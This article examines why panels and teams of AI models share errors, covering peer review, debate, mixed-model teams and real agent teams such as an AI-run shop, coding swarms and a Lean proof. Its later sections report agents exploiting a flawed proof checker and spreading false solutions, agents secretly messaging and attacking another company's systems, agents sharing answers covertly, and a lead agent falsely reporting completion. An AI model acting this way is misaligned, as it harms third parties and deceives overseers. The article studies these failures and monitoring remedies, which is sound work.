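Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, using 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. At these conferences, several reviewers first score a paper separately. The paper's authors then reply in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called an area chair decides whether to accept it. Wei and colleagues had records of the human judgments from all four stages, and they took panels of up to eight models through the same stages.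 The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026).

Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as closely as the reviewers agreed with each other, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

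A standard formula shows how correlation shrinks a panel. If n judges are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their average score is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Suppose the correlation is 0.1 for people and 0.3 for models. Then eight models are worth 8 / 3.1 = 2.6 independent judges, and three people are worth 3 / 1.2 = 2.5. These correlations are invented, but the ratio between them is within the range that Wei and colleagues found, and so is the result. With the same correlation, 100 models would be worth only 3.3 independent judges.

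Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found a similar loss on a different task. Nine leading models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. Each item had labels from 100 people. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44 in the formula.

The eight models also missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, even when Wei and colleagues pooled everything they had written about a paper. Some of those human complaints may have been mistaken, and the measure doesn't count faults that only the models found. The figure therefore shows how much of its reviewers' criticism a conference would lose if it replaced them with these models, but not which group reviews better overall.

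When the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, Newsroom America reports. The shared errors lasted through the area chair's decision. Wei and colleagues had nine AI systems play the area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's real decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. In one case, all nine accepted a paper that the conference had rejected, but most rejected it when given the human reviews. The human reviews had an advantage in this test because the real area chair had read them before deciding.

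### Why the remedies failed

Wei and colleagues tested six remedies, including using more varied models, highlighting weaknesses the reviewers had missed, and discouraging conformity. None of the six both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Both requirements are necessary because, as with averaged estimates, variety alone doesn't make a group more accurate. A remedy has to lead some reviewers to correct judgments that the others miss.

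The three remedies probably fell short for different reasons. Discouraging conformity can stop the reviewers from drifting together during discussion, but that only restores their first scores, whose errors were already correlated. Changing the mix of models can't add much when the panel already covers eight model families and their errors still overlap. Pointing out missed weaknesses gives the reviewers something new to consider, but a reviewer can accept that a weakness exists and still give it too little weight. If all the reviewers get the same reminder, their scores are also likely to move in the same direction.

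### Pooling faults and pooling scores

Some results on AI reviewers look much better for mixed panels. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial tools review them. The best system caught 71 of the errors and the worst caught 30, but together the systems caught 93. Litvak concludes that combining systems is a powerful way to find faults because they catch partly different errors.

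This is compatible with what Wei and colleagues found, because the two tasks combine the reviewers' work differently. A panel that lists faults needs only one member to notice each fault, whereas a panel that scores a paper averages its members' scores, so a fault that only one of eight reviewers noticed barely changes the result. Planted errors are also easier to recognize than the weaknesses human reviewers write about, such as an experiment that doesn't support the paper's main claim.

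The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions, in which Litvak had deleted information from a paper. More reviewers of the same kind might not catch these, because noticing a missing detail requires some idea of what the paper should contain, whereas a contradiction is visible on the page.

Litvak also didn't measure how many false alarms came with the 93. The comparison wasn't matched for budget either, since the 93 pooled the work of every system and the 71 came from the best one alone. Repeated reviews by the best system would also have found more than 71, though nobody knows how many more.

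Models can also differ in ways that don't help a panel. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) had four models review 200 articles already published in journals such as *Nature* and *Cell*. One model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. The two disagreed on most articles, but the second model's verdicts couldn't help a panel tell good articles from bad ones because it judged them all harshly. When Hamroun planted one serious flaw in each article, the models' detection rates ranged from 17.0% to 60.5%, so they also differed in skill, which mattered more.

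### The developer's name is a poor guide

Developers usually build a mixed team by taking models from different companies. This would work well if models from the same company tended to fail on the same questions and models from different companies didn't. Zinner and Beacon Bot grouped models by which questions they failed and compared the groups with the model families. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance, the result was 0.012 for the older results and −0.071 for the new questions, so knowing which company made each model was almost no help in predicting which models failed together. Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same company were more alike, but the effect was modest compared with the large overlap between models from different companies.

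*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a system in which some models proposed verdicts and an auditor model checked them before the system certified a result. The large Qwen model that otherwise judged the claims shared more errors with Google's Gemma than with a smaller Qwen model, although the researchers had expected an auditor from another family to share fewer. Using Gemma as the auditor did not reduce the share of certified results that were wrong.

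How differently the two stages erred did matter. The researchers measured how often each arrangement and the large Qwen model judging alone were right or wrong on the same items, beyond what chance would produce. The arrangement least like that judge, at 0.34, improved on it by 10.0 points, while the arrangement most like it, at 0.65, improved on it by 3.0. Both used only Qwen models, and the useful difference came from pairing a model that hesitated to commit to a verdict with one that decided readily. The pattern is only suggestive because there were just six arrangements and two judges. The gain also looks smaller because the small Qwen model, judging alone, reached the same accuracy in 46 seconds.

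In one of Zinner and Beacon Bot's tests, switching one system to a different model clearly made two systems' failures overlap less than giving it a different source of evidence did. This happened in both trials, contrary to their prediction. The switch also changed other things, such as the service that ran the model, so the result can't be attributed to the change of developer alone.

Different models may still fail together when they share the same evidence. In a follow-up, *When Models Fail to Repair the Same Mistake* (2026), Zinner and Beacon Bot gave eight systems damaged records to repair. In one condition, all eight received the same damaged version, and in the other, each received a version drawn separately. The average failure rate was similar, at 59.9% with the same version and 59.2% with separate ones, but the share of records on which all eight failed was 6.98% with the same version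 and 4.59% with separate ones. The study didn't meet the standard Zinner and Beacon Bot had set for confirming the effect, partly because they weighted the data differently from their plan, so it is weak evidence.

### Personas and temperature

Using several models is inconvenient, so developers often try to get variety from one model instead. They can write role prompts that give each agent a persona (a character or way of thinking), or vary the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are.

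In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng tested debating agents with personas on 23 small open-weight models. They used 50 deliberately odd personas, including a Zen master who speaks in riddles. For each model, they searched for the team whose personas were furthest apart in the model's internal representations. These teams did worse than agents that debated without personas. On tests of grade-school math and everyday reasoning, the significant losses ranged from 2.1 to 4.4 points.

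The loss in accuracy doesn't seem to come from personas being too strange to debate with. The researchers built 11 teams for each model, ranging from the most similar personas to the most different, and the most similar ones did the most damage. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on grade-school math, 4.2 on general knowledge and 7.3 on everyday reasoning. As the personas became more different, accuracy stayed level or recovered a little.

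So the personas hurt performance, and varying them slightly reduced the harm. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a character uses up capacity that a small model needs for the question. Stronger models lost less, which fits this explanation. Llama 4 Scout, the largest model, scored 4 and 2 points higher on two tests with varied personas than with a vote over separate answers, but this result comes from a single model.

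Teams with more varied personas also didn't disagree any more often in their first answers, even though the personas were meant to create disagreement. An agent told to think like a Zen master apparently wrote differently but still chose the same option.

Ferreira and colleagues found that mixing temperatures within a vote had almost no effect on accuracy. Compared with using the same temperature for every answer, it changed accuracy by at most 0.41 points, and none of the changes was distinguishable from chance. Randomness can change which mistakes a model makes, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks.

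### Do mixed teams give better answers?

Ferreira and colleagues also built 230 mixed teams and compared each debate with a vote by the same models. In the main comparison, three different models debated for three rounds, producing nine answers. For the vote, each model wrote three separate answers, also making nine. For teams of five agents, the vote used 15 answers. The table shows averages across four tests, which cover arithmetic, grade-school math, general knowledge and everyday reasoning.

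| Team | Number of teams | Debate | Vote by the same models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | 80 | 88.4% | 89.4% |
| Two models, the stronger one twice | 15 | 83.0% | 85.7% |
| Two models, the weaker one twice | 15 | 79.8% | 81.4% |
| Four models, the strongest one twice | 20 | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| Four models, the weakest one twice | 20 | 90.5% | 90.0% |

For teams of three different models, debate scored about one point lower than voting, and the gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions. The median difference was zero, with many ties. Teams of four models did equally well with debate or voting.

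Mixing models did have one benefit in the debates. When the first answers produced a wrong majority, mixed teams overturned it 63.7% of the time, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. A likely reason is that the dissenting agent in a mixed team may be a stronger model that has knowledge the others lack, whereas copies all have the same knowledge.

Overturning wrong majorities didn't put debate ahead of voting, for two reasons. First, agents also abandoned right answers. Across the debates, they made a helpful change in 7.6% of cases and a harmful one in 4.0%. Second, the vote used nine answers, and the six added to the original three often corrected the same wrong majority without any discussion. Most of the gain from debate came after one exchange, when average accuracy in ten mixed teams rose from 84.6% to 87.2%, and more rounds added nothing.

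Mixing models helped weaker teams, whether or not they debated. In 19 cases on general knowledge and everyday reasoning, a debating team of weak or middling models beat its own best member by at least 10 points. In those cases, a vote by the same models without debate beat the best member by 16.4 points, compared with 13.5 for debate.

The strength of a team's models mattered more than their diversity. Teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, teams of three middling models 87.0% and teams of three weak models 75.6%. Teams of mixed strength scored in between, in line with the strength of their members. After accounting for strength, including more model families brought no gain.

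### Why some studies favor mixing and others don't

The members' skill explains many of the conflicting results. Suppose two weaker agents join one that is right 90% of the time, and the three decide by majority vote. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, which is the best case for mixing.

| Accuracy of each weaker agent | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|
| 60% | 79.2% |
| 75% | 90.0% |
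| 85% | 95.2% |

The weaker agents must each be right at least 75% of the time for the team to do as well as its best member. If they share some of that member's mistakes, they generally need to be right even more often. Codex's review of Claude's programs failed in much the same way.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had stronger and weaker models debate and found that accuracy could fall as the debate went on, even when the stronger models were in the majority. Agents often gave up right answers after reading a peer's faulty reasoning. Debate therefore lets a weak agent change a strong agent's vote as well as cast a bad vote of its own.

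Studies also differ in what they compare a mixed team with. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found that debate often failed to beat simple methods that use one model, but that debates among different models did better than debates among copies of one model. A mixed team can do better than a team of copies and still lose to a vote by its own members, as it did in the study by Ferreira and colleagues.

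A harder test is to compare a mixed team with one that spends the same budget on its best model. Wenzhe Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, using a method in which several models each draft an answer and another model combines the drafts. Replacing the different models with repeated drafts from the single best one raised scores by 6.6% on a test of following instructions, and by 3.8% on average across tests that included general knowledge, math and reasoning about code. Mixing usually lowered the average quality of the drafts, and the final answer depended more on quality than on variety. Mixing was most competitive when the models were about equally good and had different strengths, which is also when Song's and Litvak's reviewers could add to each other's findings.

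How much a team can gain from differences among its members also depends on the task, as it did for listing faults and scoring papers. Mixing models can help more with general knowledge questions than with arithmetic, because one model may have learned a fact that another hasn't. In Ferreira and colleagues' experiments, only one type of mixed team significantly beat its matched vote. It had four different models, with the weakest included twice, and it won by 2.8 points on general knowledge, which fits this explanation. With so many comparisons, though, one win could easily be luck.

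Finally, a mixed debate may beat a single answer because it makes more attempts, as with teams of copies. But Ferreira and colleagues found that debate can also score misleadingly low because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. A long debate among models that reason at length may exceed that limit, so the last answers come back empty and count as wrong. This happened to five of their models. In one comparison, debate appeared to trail voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 when the researchers raised the limit for those models and reran the affected debates.

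## What has happened in agent teams at work on real tasks?

Researchers have tested these remedies mostly on questions with an answer key. A team that runs a shop or writes a large program usually doesn't have one, so its operators have to decide what will check the work. They can use another agent, which may have the same blind spots as the team, or an outside check that isn't a language model, such as a test, a proof checker or a person.

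Several operators have described how well their checks worked. Each account covers one team or a few runs, without a control group. The operators usually changed several things at once, and most of them sell the models or tools involved. These accounts can therefore show that a failure happens in practice, how it got past the team's checks, and what the operators tried next, but not how often it occurs or how much a remedy helps.

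### A shop with an AI manager

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent named Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius at first worked alone, on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and lost money. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which the operators moved Claudius to newer models, gave it better tools and added a manager agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial requests. Both agents ran on the same model.

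Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash agreed about 89% of the time. Cash also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the revenue entirely. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic thinks this may have been in spite of Cash. The Claude reviewers in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment were similarly lenient and approved most of the wrong code.

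In one case, an employee proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius saw no problem, and Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Cash canceled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. The model's training data may well have covered the law, but neither agent checked whether the contract was legal. The shop had no critic assigned to look for legal problems. If the training data did cover the law, such a critic might have caught the mistake even on the same model.

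Claudius also deferred to a majority that may not have existed. While staff were voting on a name for the manager, one employee claimed that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg," the suggestion of a colleague named Mihir. Claudius believed this without evidence and eventually announced that Mihir was the new chief executive. The operators had to give the job back to Cash.

Procedures helped Claudius more than its manager, Cash, did. Anthropic told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before making an offer, which raised its prices and made its promises more realistic. The inventory system also started showing what the shop had paid for each item. These changes gave Claudius new information, while Cash mostly applied the same judgment a second time. Claudius also couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to be involved in every purchase.

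The shop's other new agent, which designed merchandise, was more successful than Cash. Anthropic credits this partly to the clear separation between that agent's job and Claudius's. Fortune (2026) reports that each of Andon Labs' later businesses has a lead agent acting as chief executive, with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics.

### Quality control in a coding team

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has run teams of hundreds of agents for days or weeks on large programs, including a web browser. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes the first teams, which had no hierarchy. Their agents chose their own tasks, avoided the hard ones and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated planners, which create tasks, from workers, which carry them out. It also tried an "integrator" agent to control quality and resolve conflicts between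 changes, and a judge agent to decide whether the work was finished.

Cursor removed the integrator because hundreds of workers had to pass their changes through it. In February, Lin explained in *Towards self-driving codebases* that a later version also removed the judge, since agents seemed reasonably good at following instructions to the end. The lead agent in that version sometimes claimed to be finished when it wasn't, and it behaved oddly in other ways. Lin blames overload, because the lead agent had to plan, review code, merge changes and decide when to stop. That is plausible, but the judge used to decide when to stop, and without it nothing checked the lead agent's decision.

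Cursor's next design still had no judge, and it gave planning to agents that write no code. When a worker finishes a task, it sends its planner a report that includes any concerns and any departures from the instructions. This lets a worker object because of something it found, without being told to disagree. But a worker knows nothing about the larger system, so it can't easily object to the overall plan. An early version of the browser had a design that could never have grown into a full browser. Lin traces this to the original instructions, which the agents followed as given.

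When Cursor required every change to be completely correct before it entered the shared code, one typo could stop the whole team, and many agents would rush to fix the same error. Lin decided to tolerate a small, steady error rate and suggested a cleanup pass before each release.

By July, Cursor was using several kinds of reviewers. Lin writes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that some reviewers saw everything the worker had done, others saw only the result, and others saw only the codebase. Some ran on different models. Lin found that no single kind caught everything but that they complemented one another. In Song's planted-error tests, different reviewers also caught partly different errors. Lin suspects that the reviewers did a lot to keep quality up, but gives no figures for any one kind, and the new system also changed how agents recorded decisions, merged their work and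 split up large files.

Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each build a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. It graded the results with millions of database queries whose correct answers were known. The agents didn't know this test existed, so they couldn't write code just to pass it, and people checked the code and the record of each run for cheating. After four hours, the new system's four teams got 73% to 85% of the queries right, compared with 11% to 77% for the old system's teams. All four new teams eventually got every query right.

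Even a good outside check measures only some of what matters. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 did the work, both the old system and the new one eventually passed the whole test. The old system needed 64,305 lines of code for the database engine, and the new one needed 9,908. That difference matters to anyone maintaining the code, but the test couldn't detect it.

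Cursor chose models by role to save money, not to reduce shared errors. A team with Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, while a team that used only GPT-5.5 cost $10,565, and Lin judged their quality similar. In January, Lin preferred GPT-5.2 for long tasks because Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, but by July a newer Opus model was doing the planning.

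### A proof that agents and programs both checked

Mathematics offers unusually strong outside checks. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that software can verify each step. The agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform that members of Columbia University's DAPLab helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes it as a tree of statements linked by proofs. An agent can split a hard statement into smaller ones that others can prove separately.

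Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes several layers of checks:

| Check | Who or what did it | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Review of a statement, usually before work on it began | Another Claude agent | A statement that is false as written |
| Check of each proof separately | Lean | A faulty step in that proof |
| Rebuild of all 29,511 theorems as one project | Lean | Gaps between proofs, or hidden assumptions |
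| Comparison with a reference file | A third-party program | A final theorem that isn't really Fermat's |
| Second check of the finished proof | An independent version of Lean's core | A bug in Lean's own core |

Only the first check relied on a language model's judgment, but it could catch false statements that the others couldn't. Lean will accept a proof that depends on a smaller statement nobody has proved yet. If that statement is false, the agents can waste days trying to prove it without any warning from Lean. The reviews caught several false statements early.

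The reviewers also made mistakes, and other agents on the team sometimes caught them. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false statement because it had reasoned through a case without calculating it. Another agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to write a proof. That evening, another agent objected to a second statement that a reviewer had approved. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the error and decided to post a correction.

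In these cases, copies of one model corrected one another, which they often fail to do in experiments. One likely reason is that a counterexample is easy to confirm, so the reviewer didn't have to weigh one agent's opinion against another's. In the first case, the agent that found the mistake also had new information, from a calculation the reviewer had skipped. But Claude chose most of the published excerpts itself, and they don't show how many false statements got past every reviewer.

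The agents were also careful not to claim more than the checks had established. When the platform marked the whole theorem as proved, a person on the team asked whether the job was done. An agent replied that the platform had only checked each proof separately, and that until the full rebuild succeeded, people should call the theorem proved "pending the independent re-check." The rebuild and both third-party tools later confirmed the proof.

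Those checks show that the proof is correct but not that it is well organized. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word. The proof also establishes several famous theorems only in the special cases it needs.

In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a second attempt with 1,000 agents. One lead agent divided the work among 999 helpers, which shared notes through a database. A grader checked their proofs, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden) checked every command before it ran, and an offline monitor reviewed what the agents had done. Anthropic assigned no critics and gave the agents no advice on how to organize. The team finished in 28.7 hours, and its proof was one-seventh as long as the first attempt's.

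This shows that a lead agent can be useful without being a good judge of the work. Cash's approval was often the only check on Claudius's decisions, while the lead agent here just had to divide up the work, because the grader decided whether a proof was valid. The result doesn't show that reviewers were unnecessary, because the second team used a newer model and started with 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the first proof. With so many correct statements to work from, its agents had fewer chances to pursue false ones.

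### When the outside check fails

An outside check can also be flawed, and a team that shares what it learns can quickly spread a way to exploit the flaw. Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 100 agents work together on 71 mathematics problems, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same core instructions. According to tbreak, one agent found a flaw in the simple program that checked the proofs. False solutions then spread through the team's shared library to all the remaining problems within 27 minutes.

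Without prompting from a person, some of the agents inspected the false solutions, warned the others, refused to continue and filed complaints. This was authentic dissent, and it came from copies of one model. The objections didn't stop the false solutions from spreading, but a person could have acted on the warnings. Cursor's hidden test and the two outside checkers used on the Fermat proof make this kind of cheating harder, because an agent would have to fool a check it doesn't know about or several checks.

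In some incidents, nobody has found any sign of dissent. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, by Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviewed several of them in August 2026. In the most serious, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests found an unintended way to exchange messages and attacked another company's systems. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson noted that there was no evidence at the time that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

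Anderson suggests that an agent was unlikely to find the messages unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If so, the agents most likely to object never saw the messages, and the group consisted mostly of agents already inclined to cheat. This would be closer to a shared error than to conformity, although the messages probably made it worse because they contained encouragement and working methods. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI had deliberately turned off its monitoring for these tests and outside investigations were still under way in August.

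Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes an earlier and less serious case in which agents that were supposed to look up information on the web found a way to share answers on a public website. Researchers found about 18,000 of their posts. The activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI learned of it, probably because the company intervened.

Anderson recommends that a team's monitor always be a different model from the one it monitors, ideally from another model family. That should help when something in the team's situation pushes every copy of one model toward the same bad behavior. But models from different families also share many errors, so a monitor from another family still isn't independent of the team. Anderson adds that a monitor can't solve the problem if developers keep rewarding the bad behavior in training, since the agents may learn to hide it.
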